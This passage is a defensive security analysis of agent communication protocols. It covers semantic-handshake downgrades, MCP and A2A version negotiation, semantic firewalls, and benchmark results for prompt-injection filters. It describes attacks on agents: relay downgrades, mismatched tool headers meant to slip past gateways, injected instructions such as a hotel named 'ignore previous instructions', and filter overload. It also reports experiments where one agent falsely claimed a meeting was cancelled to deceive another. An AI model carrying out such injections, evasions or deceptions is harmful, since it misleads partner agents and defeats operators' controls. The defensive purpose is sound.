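The closest existing project is AGNTCY, a collection of agent infrastructure that Cisco helped develop. It moved to the Linux Foundation in July 2025 (The Letter Two, *Linux Foundation Takes Charge of AGNTCY*, 2025). AGNTCY's *Open Agentic Schema Framework* provides a standard vocabulary for describing agents' skills and the fields they work in. Companies can add private extensions and run their own servers to validate records, which resembles version 3's combination of public and private contexts. The vocabulary describes what an agent can do, such as book flights, but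 it does not define what a booking means in a message. The framework's overview covers validation but not signatures or revocation.

The Linux Foundation also hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, the home of MCP. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) lists American Express, Global Payments and JPMorgan Chase among the members that joined in February. The Agentic AI Foundation could plausibly host a payment context, since several companies that would have to agree on one are already members, but its main projects so far are protocols and software.

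Other work deals with agents' identities and permissions. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for agent certificates and for revoking access tokens. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes a directory that would check an agent's certificate, including whether the certificate authority had revoked it. The published algorithm rejects a certificate if it finds a revocation, but it doesn't specify what to do if the revocation server doesn't respond. A developer who followed it exactly could therefore reproduce the browsers' soft-fail problem.

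W3C has gone furthest on definitions, with its rules for checking the contexts behind a signed credential. But each application still decides which contexts it accepts, and the rules don't create a body to decide for a whole industry.

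## What does encrypting the handshake protect?

Even if an authority has signed every context, two agents still have to choose one, and an attacker can interfere with the choice. In version 3 of the Cisco paper, Fleming and colleagues identify two threats to the semantic handshake. The first is to privacy, because the opening agent lists the contexts it supports, and an entry such as `military-logistics:v3.2` or `high-frequency-trading:v1.0` exposes what the agent's owner does. The second is the semantic downgrade, in which someone between the agents deletes the newest version from that list.

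### One deleted version number

In the earlier voucher example, version 1.0 of the payment context lets a customer spend the same gift voucher twice, and version 2.0 fixes this. A shop's agent and the voucher issuer's agent each support both versions, because some of their other partners haven't upgraded. Their messages pass through a relay that a dishonest customer has taken over.

| Message | What the sender sends | What the receiver gets |
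|---|---|---|
| SL-HELLO, shop to issuer | Payment 2.0, payment 1.0 | Payment 1.0 |
| SL-SELECT, issuer to shop | Payment 1.0 | Payment 1.0 |
| SL-LOCK, shop to issuer | Payment 1.0 | Payment 1.0 |

The attacker alters only the first message. The issuer's agent and the shop's agent each conclude that the other side hasn't upgraded, so both accept version 1.0, which still has a valid signature. The customer can then spend a voucher twice.

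Because agents reuse an agreed context, an attacker who controls the relay for an hour could leave the two companies on version 1.0 until one of them repeats the handshake. Nobody appears to have tried this on working agents.

### Encryption by the hop and from end to end

TLS protects a connection between two neighbouring machines. A message sent through one relay uses two TLS connections, and the relay decrypts it from the first and re-encrypts it for the second. Someone tapping the cable can't read the list, but the relay can read and edit it. TLS alone would therefore not have prevented the voucher fraud.

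Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an encryption standard for group conversations that the IETF published in 2023, protects messages from relays too. The sending agent encrypts each message with keys that only the members of the conversation hold, and a receiver can detect any change to the encrypted text. Fleming and colleagues want SL-HELLO and SL-SELECT to travel inside such a channel. A hostile relay could then block the handshake, but it couldn't read the list or shorten it.

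This requires the agents to set up encryption before the semantic handshake. TLS normally sends its own opening list unencrypted because the two sides don't have keys yet, but the semantic handshake can happen after they do. The drawback is that two agents with no prior contact have to set up a secure channel before they find out whether they share a context.

Version 3 relies on SLIM, Cisco's messaging protocol, for the MLS channel. *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)*, a November 2026 draft by Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, describes a network of routing nodes that forward messages by name without inspecting their contents. But MLS and TLS on each hop are both optional in SLIM. If an operator leaves MLS off, the routing nodes can read the handshake.

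SLIM's identity check is also optional. The draft warns that an agent's name in the network does not prove who it is. An agent that skips the check could set up a working encrypted channel with an impostor and send its list there.

### Comparing what each side saw

Two agents can detect a deletion even if the handshake is unencrypted. Each agent hashes a transcript of the messages it sent and received. In the voucher example, the shop's transcript starts with "2.0, 1.0" and the issuer's with "1.0", so the hashes differ. The agents have to sign the hashes they exchange, because otherwise the relay could replace them with matching ones.

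Version 3 doesn't include this step, but it would fit into the existing messages. The issuer's agent could add to SL-SELECT a signed hash of the SL-HELLO it received, and the shop's agent would find the mismatch before locking anything. The check is largely unnecessary when the two agents share an MLS channel, but would still help where MLS is off or ends at a gateway.

TLS gained this protection slowly. SSL 2.0, its predecessor from 1995, had no check on the handshake, so an attacker could delete the strong encryption methods from a browser's list. SSL 3.0 added a check the following year, but attackers later found two ways around it.

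The POODLE attack of 2014 relied on browsers treating a failed connection as a sign of an outdated server and trying again with an older protocol version. The attacker only had to block each attempt until the browser offered SSL 3.0, whose encryption had a serious flaw. The check succeeded because the attacker hadn't edited any list and every message in that last handshake was genuine.

In the Logjam attack of 2015, the attacker edited the list so that the server chose a deliberately weak type of key, a leftover from old American export rules. The check at the end of the handshake depended on that key, so an attacker who broke it quickly enough could forge the check.

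TLS 1.3 has defences against both. In *RFC 8446*, the original 2018 standard, the transcript hash covers every handshake message from the browser's opening list onwards. The server signs that hash with its long-term key, which tampering with the list doesn't weaken.

When a TLS 1.3 server uses an older version for a connection, it puts a fixed mark in the last eight bytes of a random number it sends. A browser that supports 1.3 disconnects if it finds the mark, because both sides could have used 1.3. Developers can forget to include the mark, and an old report in Mozilla's bug tracker describes a server that left it out for TLS 1.0 and 1.1.

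The most thorough repair was to get rid of the old versions. The IETF declared TLS 1.0 and 1.1 obsolete in 2021, 22 years after publishing TLS 1.0, and a draft revision of TLS 1.3 (IETF, 2024) forbade negotiating either one.

The minimum version in Version 3 does the same for contexts, even without encryption or a transcript check. Only one of the two agents needs the rule, but it has to be a setting in that agent's own software, because the relay could delete a minimum that appeared only in the handshake.

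A minimum version also shuts out honest partners that haven't upgraded, so a company might delay setting one. Until it does, a transcript check would at least keep a relay from forcing version 1.0 on two agents that both support 2.0.

### How MCP and A2A settle on a version

MCP and A2A don't negotiate contexts, but the two sides must still agree on a protocol version. MCP dropped its opening handshake in July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), every request now states its version. A server that doesn't support that version returns an error listing the ones it does, and the client should pick one and retry. This leaves no opening list to shorten, but a relay that can alter traffic could forge the error and list only an old version.

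MCP's rules for dealing with older servers bring back some of the risk that POODLE exploited. A client that supports both generations of MCP can try a modern request first. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers connections over the web, the client should fall back to the old handshake if it receives a 400 error with an empty or unfamiliar body. A hostile relay could send an empty 400 itself. The client should also remember which generation the server belongs to, so one forged reply could have a lasting effect.

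The official TypeScript development kit limits this risk if developers choose the right setting. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* describes three:

- The default uses the old protocol throughout.
- "Auto" tries the new protocol and falls back if the server seems to be old.
- "Pin" connects only with the new protocol, which amounts to a minimum version.

Even "auto" is stricter about falling back than browsers were in 2014. On a web connection, a timeout, a refused login or a server failure produces an error instead of a fallback, so an attacker can't force the old protocol just by blocking traffic.

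According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), an A2A agent's published card lists its addresses in order of preference, each with a protocol version. The client takes the first address it can use and states the version in a header on every request. If the header is missing, the server must assume version 0.3, the predecessor of 1.0. ADK-Rust's *adk-server 0.8.4*, a library for building A2A servers, follows this rule and accepts both versions.

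A relay could therefore relabel a request as 0.3 by deleting its header. This would probably cause an error rather than a working downgrade, because version 1.0 renamed so many fields and commands that software for 0.3 could rarely process the message. Support for 0.3 is also off by default in 1.0 servers, according to *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*.

Deleting the 1.0 entries from the card more closely resembles the semantic downgrade. A signature on the card would expose the change, but signing is optional, so the attacker could delete the signature too. The signature checker in A2A's Python kit rejects unsigned cards, according to Ghumare, but developers have to remember to use it. Even if they do, an old signed card that lists only 0.3 might pass if the publisher still uses the same key. Anbiaee and colleagues also list the lack of version pinning as a weakness of agent protocols.

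### When the attacker is the other agent

Encryption hides the handshake from relays but not from the other agent, which has to read the list of supported contexts to answer it. An attacker can set up an agent that sells something popular and collect the lists of every agent that contacts it. If a defence contractor's agent opens a conversation about hotel rooms by listing everything it supports, the hotel learns that it supports `military-logistics`. The obvious remedy is to list only the contexts that the conversation might need, though the agents would then need another handshake if the subject changes.

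The answering agent reveals less because it names only the context it selects. An attacker can still probe it by sending a long list of guesses, removing whichever one the agent selects, and trying again. If the agent supports five of the guesses, the attacker learns all five after five handshakes, and a sixth confirms that the agent supports none of the rest. An agent can make this harder by answering only partners whose identity it has checked and by limiting how often each may try.

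A dishonest partner can also cause the downgrade by lying about which versions it supports. In the voucher example, a customer's own agent could claim to support only payment 1.0. The MLS channel would still work correctly and the two transcripts would match, because no relay has altered the message. Of the protections discussed so far, only requiring a minimum version would stop this, which makes it the most valuable of them, at least against flaws that someone has already found and fixed.

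An MLS channel will also deliver false definitions from a member that an attacker has taken over. In a SLIM group, one participant acts as moderator and can remove the compromised agent, which then can't decrypt later messages. But someone has to notice the compromise first, and by then the other agents may have stored its false definitions.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, a survey of agent security by Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), describes a broader form of downgrade called negotiation poisoning. In the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), agents can agree on a message format by discussing it in ordinary language. A hostile agent could invent a compatibility problem to persuade its partner to switch from structured JSON to plain text, which has no defined fields to validate.

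Wibowo and Polyzos warn that agents may give up their safeguards to reach agreement, but they don't report testing the attack. They say that ways to enforce "Minimum Security Baselines" in such negotiations are unexplored. A baseline is harder to write for ANP than for numbered contexts, because formats invented during a conversation have no version numbers to compare. The operator could let the models negotiate freely and have ordinary code check the result against a list of acceptable formats. This would protect the agent however persuasive its partner was, but it would rule out some of the improvised formats that ANP is meant to allow.

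### What relays and observers can still learn

*From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, a 2026 paper on agent communication, notes that neither TLS nor SLIM's use of MLS is meant to hide who communicates with whom. SLIM's routing nodes need the sender's and receiver's names to deliver a message. These names are readable and have the form organisation/namespace/service/id, where the company chooses the first three parts. If a company names its service "military-logistics", the name reveals the service's purpose even when the handshake is encrypted. The company could choose a less descriptive name, but other agents also use these names to find services.

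Message sizes also reveal information, because encrypted text is about as long as the original. The name `urn:contexts:travel:v2.1` has 24 characters and `urn:contexts:military-logistics:v3.2` has 36. An SL-SELECT message contains only one context name, so an observer who knows the common contexts could guess which one the agents chose. Padding every handshake message to the same length would prevent this and add little data, since handshakes are short and rare.

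Timing is harder to disguise. Wibowo and Polyzos point out that an observer can infer a company's intentions from how often its agents exchange messages, how much they send and when. A sudden burst of traffic between a fund's agent and several brokers may be informative even if the messages are unreadable. The fund could hide the burst by sending dummy messages all day, but it would have to pay for the extra traffic.

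Some agents have already published what the encryption is supposed to hide, because A2A cards, which list an agent's skills, are normally public. Ghumare describes an extended card that an agent shows only to callers who have proved their identity. A company could list sensitive skills there, but strangers searching for those skills wouldn't find the company's agent.

### Encryption that blinds the firewall

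End-to-end encryption conflicts with another part of version 3. The semantic firewall can run beside each agent or at a gateway that protects many agents, but a gateway in the middle of an MLS channel sees only encrypted text. Fleming and colleagues propose both the channel and the gateway without explaining how they would work together. A company has four main options:

| Arrangement | What the firewall can read | Main cost |
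|---|---|---|
| Run a firewall beside each agent | Everything its agent receives | Many firewalls to maintain, and an intruder on the agent's machine may be able to switch one off |
| End the encryption at the gateway | Everything | The gateway can also alter messages, and one break-in exposes every agent |
| Make the gateway a member of the conversation | Everything | Partners must accept an extra reader, and agents must wait for its approval |
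| Copy a few fields outside the encryption | Only those fields | Relays can read the fields too, and nobody inspects the free text |

Ending the encryption at the gateway is usual on the web, and it suits companies that already trust the gateway's operator. But the gateway would then have the same power as the relay in the voucher example, so anyone who took it over could delete payment 2.0 from every handshake that passed through.

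Adding the gateway to the conversation is safer in this respect. Members of an MLS group sign their messages, so the gateway could read a message but couldn't change it unnoticed. However, a group message goes to every member, and an agent might act on it before the gateway finished inspecting it. To prevent this, the agent would have to hold each message until the gateway approved it, which would add a delay and stop all work if the gateway failed.

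MCP already copies some message fields into the headers of each web request for gateways to read, though it does this to simplify routing, not because the rest of the message is end-to-end encrypted. The headers repeat the protocol version, the request type and, for a tool call, the tool's name. The tool's author can add selected parameters. A gateway can then block a tool by name without opening the body.

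An attacker could try to get past such a gateway by naming a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) therefore requires servers to compare the two and reject any mismatch. Earlier versions had no such rule, so the attacker could then declare an old version, hoping the server skips the comparison. This kind of downgrade can defeat a firewall even when the definitions are sound. The MCP specification advises gateways that enforce rules based on these headers to reject requests that declare an old version or none.

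For most companies, it seems better to divide the work between a gateway and a firewall beside each agent than to do it all in one place. The gateway can limit each sender's messages using the names that SLIM leaves visible, while the firewall reads the decrypted content. The firewall would also have to enforce version 3's limit of ten ambiguous queries a minute, because the gateway can't tell those queries from other messages.

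## What can a semantic firewall stop?

A semantic firewall checks each message after the semantic layer has validated it and before the agent's model receives it. Fleming and colleagues give it two functions, authorisation, which controls which senders may use which concepts and up to what amount, and content inspection, which looks for instructions hidden in the text. Ordinary code can check a sender and an amount against a list of rules, but recognising a hidden instruction requires judging what a sentence is meant to do.

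### Three messages and two rules

Version 3 of the Cisco paper gives a few example rules, including the limit of ten ambiguous queries a minute. Another rejects any payment message above 10,000 dollars unless the sender holds a credential called `high-value-authorized`. A third lets the agent Retailer-7 use the concept `decision_contingency` but forbids the agent Public-WebApp-3 from using it. This concept presumably covers order rules like the one in the beer example.

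Suppose a supplier's firewall applies the payment rule and the concept rule to three messages:

| Message | What the firewall compares | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public-WebApp-3, which has no credential, sends a payment message for 12,000 dollars | Amount and credential | Rejected |
| Public-WebApp-3 sends an order rule: increase the order by 10 units | Sender and concept | Rejected |
| Retailer-7 sends an order rule that also tells the reader to email its inventory list to an outside address | Sender and concept | Accepted |

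These firewall rules check the sender, not the wording, so they reject the harmless order rule and accept the malicious one. They still make the attack harder. If only twenty retailers under contract may send order rules, a stranger must first take over one of them to reach that text field.

The payment rule also has gaps. A sender without the credential can split 12,000 dollars into two payments of 6,000, so the firewall would need to keep a running total for each company across all its agents. The firewall also relies on the shared context for the meaning of `amount`. If a false copy of that context defines `amount` in thousands of dollars, a payment of 50 passes the rule and the agent pays 50,000 dollars.

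To save time, Fleming and colleagues suggest that the firewall store its decisions for each pair of context and agent. This works for the concept rule, since Retailer-7's permission doesn't change between messages. Storing decisions would be a mistake for the payment rule, because a firewall that had approved a $50 payment could reuse that decision for a $12,000 one.

A firewall on incoming messages also doesn't check what the agent does next. To stop the agent from emailing out the inventory list, the supplier needs a separate rule on tool calls, such as Rajagopalan and Rao's signed policies. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose enforcing declared permissions outside the model, on both tool calls and messages, and have built a prototype of the main mechanisms.

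### Looking for hidden instructions

Fleming and colleagues list three ways to inspect content: comparing it with known injection phrases, flagging statistically unusual text, and having a language model analyse it. They call the problem an open research challenge and expect an arms race like the one over spam. They recommend that firewalls focus on authorisation and rate limits in the near term.

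Tests on agents that use tools give some idea of how well inspection works. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, built two filters by prompting ordinary language models. The Minimizer removes private data from a tool call if the tool doesn't need it. The Sanitizer reads each tool result alongside the user's request and rewrites it to remove anything that looks like an injected instruction. They compared these filters with several other defences, including a detector that flags suspected injections. The results below are percentages for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a widely used set of banking, travel, office and chat tasks.

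| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 83 | 50 |
| Detector | 8 | 41 | 21 |
| Minimizer | 18 | 70 | 50 |
| Sanitizer | 0 | 74 | 69 |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 0 | 58 | 59 |

The detector stopped most attacks but halved the ordinary work the agent completed. On τ-bench, a test with longer conversations, it stopped every attack but cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 52 to 7 per cent.

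The Sanitizer did much better, but the paper's claim of perfect security on four benchmarks is too strong. On one of them, Agent Security Bench, 16 per cent of attacks still succeeded. Bhagwatkar and colleagues blame the benchmark, with some justification, because it forced the attacker's tools on the agent. When they removed this feature, attack success without any defence fell from 74 to 9 per cent. They also found that the attacks in existing benchmarks were weak, so the zero attack success rates are weaker evidence that the Sanitizer works.

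They report that the Sanitizer raised no false alarms and missed fewer than 1 per cent of attacks. But they also examined nine harmless tasks that agents failed more often with the Sanitizer in place. In two of them, it had deleted something the agent needed, which a user would call a false alarm.

Filtering would be harder for a supplier's firewall than for the Sanitizer. In these tests, the user's request was trustworthy and the tool results were supposed to supply information, so any instruction in a tool result was suspicious. A trading partner's order rule is supposed to be an instruction, so the firewall would have to keep "increase the order by 10 units" and delete the request for the inventory list. It could reasonably keep or delete a request to confirm stock levels with a planning desk.

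Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Flow Firewall*, describe a more elaborate filter called TokenWall. It inspects text that is about to enter an agent's memory, reach a tool or leave the system, in up to three stages:

1. Fixed rules look for explicit signs of danger, such as passwords, private network addresses and destructive commands. A few of these block the text at once, and the rest become evidence for the next stage.
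2. A small model that runs locally reads the text together with its source and destination. It can allow the text, rewrite it, block it or refer it to the agent's owner.
3. A larger model decides the cases that look ambiguous or especially harmful.

In tests on OpenClaw agents, TokenWall let through 11 of 88 attacks (12.5 per cent). ClawKeeper, the best of the rival systems, let through 13, only two more. The two systems differed more in convenience. TokenWall took 17 seconds per attack case, compared with 64 for ClawKeeper, and referred 33 per cent of the attacks to the owner instead of 69 per cent. OpenGuardrails, a rival that relied on checks that need less computation, took less than a second per case but let through 40 attacks.

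TokenWall also let through 37 of 38 harmless cases without asking anyone, adding 0.7 seconds on average. With so few cases, the true rate of false alarms could be several times higher than one in 38.

The 12.5 per cent figure counts all 29 attacks referred to owners as failures, but people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. If the owners had approved all 29, up to 40 attacks could have succeeded.

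Rewriting involves a similar trade-off. In a separate test, the small model removed the danger from 67 per cent of the hostile texts and preserved all the harmless content in the comparison cases. The larger model removed the danger from 89 per cent but deleted too much from a quarter of the harmless texts.

Both *NetInjectBench* (2026) and Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that attackers have defeated several published filters by adapting to them. An attacker can also overload a filter that runs a language model, and *From Shield to Target* measured 13 to 63 times the normal token use across eight models. The TokenWall study did not cover denial of service. These findings support the advice to put authorisation first and treat inspection as an extra layer.

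### Leaving no room for a sentence

Instead of judging sentences, a firewall can keep them away from the agent's model. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, do this by turning every incoming message into a closed format, a form whose fields accept only listed values, numbers, dates and a few names. A travel agent's message would go through three steps:

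1. A language model reads the message and fills in the form, with fields such as room type, star rating and price per night.
2. Ordinary code checks every entry. The room type has to be on a list (standard, deluxe or suite), and the price has to be a number. The code deletes anything that fails.
3. Hotel names have to be text, so the code replaces each one with a label such as `hotel_3` and stores the real name separately. The assistant's model sees only the label, and the software restores the name in outgoing messages.

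Even if an attacker names a hotel "ignore previous instructions", the assistant reads only `hotel_3`. The model in step 1 does read the hostile text and may obey it, but it can pass on only entries that the code accepts. A dishonest travel agent gains nothing by making this model write a false price, since the agent could quote a false price anyway. The risk is greater when an honest agent's message includes a stranger's text, such as a hotel review, because the reviewer might be able to change the price.

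The forms have 112 to 217 fields, depending on the subject, and a language model wrote them from records of harmless conversations. A company can therefore introduce this defence by itself. Its partners can keep writing in ordinary language, and nobody has to agree on a context or find an authority to sign it.

The researchers combined this converter with a second firewall that makes the user's data less specific before the assistant sees it, for example by changing a home address to "the Paris area". They tested the pair on 864 attacks in conversations about travel, property and insurance. The table shows results for the travel attacks that tried to manipulate the assistant's choices or misuse its tools. "Goals met" is the share of the task's required parts that the assistant covered during those attacks. All figures are percentages.

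| Model | Attack success without firewalls | With firewalls | Goals met without firewalls | With firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 1 | 94 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 2 | 90 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 1 | 79 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | 55 | 3 | 95 | 97 |

Across all three subjects, the success rate of attacks of this type on GPT-5 fell from 60 to 3 per cent, and that of attempts to extract private data fell from 85 to 10 per cent. For the travel attacks in the table, the converter accounted for most of the reduction. With GPT-5, it cut the success rate to 1 per cent without the second firewall.

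These figures can't be compared directly with the Sanitizer's zero on AgentDojo because the attacks were different. Every assistant except Gemini 2.5 Pro did its job at least as well with the firewalls as without them, and Gemini's small loss could be chance. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the others improved partly because manipulation no longer distracted them. The models date from 2025, but the code in step 2 works the same way whichever model it protects.

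About three quarters of the remaining failures in this category involved manipulated preferences, mostly in insurance. The attacker offered real products or add-ons that the user didn't need. Such an offer fits the form, and only the assistant can decide whether the user wants it.

If the beer order had only number fields, the firewall would drop the request for the inventory list, but it would also drop an honest retailer's note that it will double its order if a local festival goes ahead. The supplier might never learn that the note existed. The firewall could reduce this problem by telling the sender what it had dropped, much as W3C requires an error when software drops an undefined field from a credential.

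Closed formats suit subjects whose vocabulary can be listed, such as travel and insurance. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect them to work less well for programming and other open-ended tasks, where most of the content has to be text. For example, an agent can't help fix a program if it sees only the label `program_1`.

### Messages that code can check completely

The Common Business Communication Language (*CBCL*, O'Connor 2026) restricts the structure of messages instead of their vocabulary. It addresses a known security problem in which two programs may interpret the same message differently and an attacker can exploit the difference. Mastodon's restored reposts are an example. For sufficiently complex formats, no general method can determine whether two programs will always interpret messages the same way.

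CBCL therefore stays within the class of deterministic context-free languages. Every valid message in such a language has exactly one structure, which a fairly simple program can find. These languages allow nesting, so one message can contain another.

The language has eight core message types, including `tell`, `ask` and `reply`. Agents can add others by exchanging a "dialect", which is roughly CBCL's version of a shared context. A logistics dialect might define a short message, `track-shipment`, in which the sender gives a parcel number and a route. The software expands this into a full request to the tracking service, with normal priority unless the sender specifies otherwise.

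Before installing a dialect, the receiving agent checks that it follows three rules:

- No definition may refer to itself, either directly or through other definitions.
- Every dialect must declare limits on nesting, size and time. Expanded text, for example, may not exceed 8,192 characters.
- No dialect may change the meaning of a core message type.

A definition that expands into two copies of itself would grow without end, but the agent rejects it before running it because it breaks the first rule. O'Connor proved 176 theorems about the language with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One shows that adding a permitted dialect always keeps the language in its class. Checking a simple message takes less than half a millionth of a second, so these checks are practical even during a flood of messages.

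CBCL does much less against semantic injection, because its messages can still contain text, and the hostile sentence in the beer order would be a valid CBCL string. O'Connor argues that the design addresses the weakness underlying prompt injection, since the parser (the program that works out a message's structure) always keeps instructions separate from data. The parser does keep them separate, but the confusion that matters occurs later, when a language model processes the text.

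O'Connor acknowledges that CBCL guarantees syntax, not shared meaning. To help with meaning, a dialect can include worked examples, and the receiving agent can check that its own software gets the same results. This should catch honest mistakes, but an attacker who swapped the sender and receiver of a payment could swap them in the examples too.

The restrictions also rule out some useful checks. A dialect can't add up the lines of an invoice, calculate one field from the contents of another, or confirm that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. A company that wants to verify an invoice's total has to do so in separate code.

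CoordX, the system for shared records, allows more powerful rules. In the language that Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe, a rule can repeat a step, but the number of repetitions must be fixed before it starts. A rule can therefore add up an invoice, though a complicated rule may run slowly. Rules can't read a clock, so they couldn't enforce a limit of ten queries a minute.

| Format | Can a hostile sentence reach the model? | What the format or its rules can't express |
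|---|---|---|
| Schema with free-text fields | Yes | Very little, because anything can go in the text |
| Closed format | No, because names become labels | Anything its designer didn't list |
| CBCL | Yes, inside a text string | Totals, calculated fields, links to earlier messages |
| CoordX type | Yes, inside a text field | Clock times, open-ended loops, which of two parallel entries came first |

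A closed format seems the best choice for payments and routine orders, since losing expressiveness matters little there and the protection doesn't depend on spotting an attack. CBCL's rules could complement it by keeping the definitions themselves simple. Where partners need free text, the company has to accept some risk and limit what an agent can do after reading it.

### False claims from real senders

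A closed format does not stop an agent from quoting a false price. Abdelnabi and colleagues say their converter may make fraud harder to notice, because it removes the pushy language that might have aroused suspicion. They suggest comparing prices with a trusted source and flagging implausible offers, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for 30 euros a night.

Some false claims are easier to catch by checking whether the sender has the authority to make them. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "personal firewall" for each agent that would include this check. Code would first check the message's structure. An isolated language model would then compare the content with the owner's policies, the sender's authority and the agreed rules of the conversation. For example, the firewall might allow a course instructor's agent, but not a student's,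 to announce a new deadline.

The semantic firewall is only a proposal. The researchers tested agents without one, and they list the delay it would add as an open question. Their experiments do show why a firewall might help. In one, an agent that wanted a meeting falsely told another agent that its existing commitment had been cancelled. The trick worked in every run when both agents ran on GPT-5.4, and in 20 to 30 per cent of runs when one of them ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Some agents changed their calendars even after noting that nobody had confirmed the cancellation.

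Version 3's simpler rules could stop this trick without a second model if cancellations had their own field. The firewall would then accept a cancellation only from the agent that organised the meeting.

The attack in another experiment would be harder to stop. Five students' agents each asked a professor's agent about a different weekday, and an adversary combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's week. Each request was reasonable, and a rule that looked at one sender at a time would not have connected them. The professor's agent also named the events on the calendar in every run. A rule that allowed it to share only free times would have hidden those names, but the adversary could still have worked out when the professor was busy.
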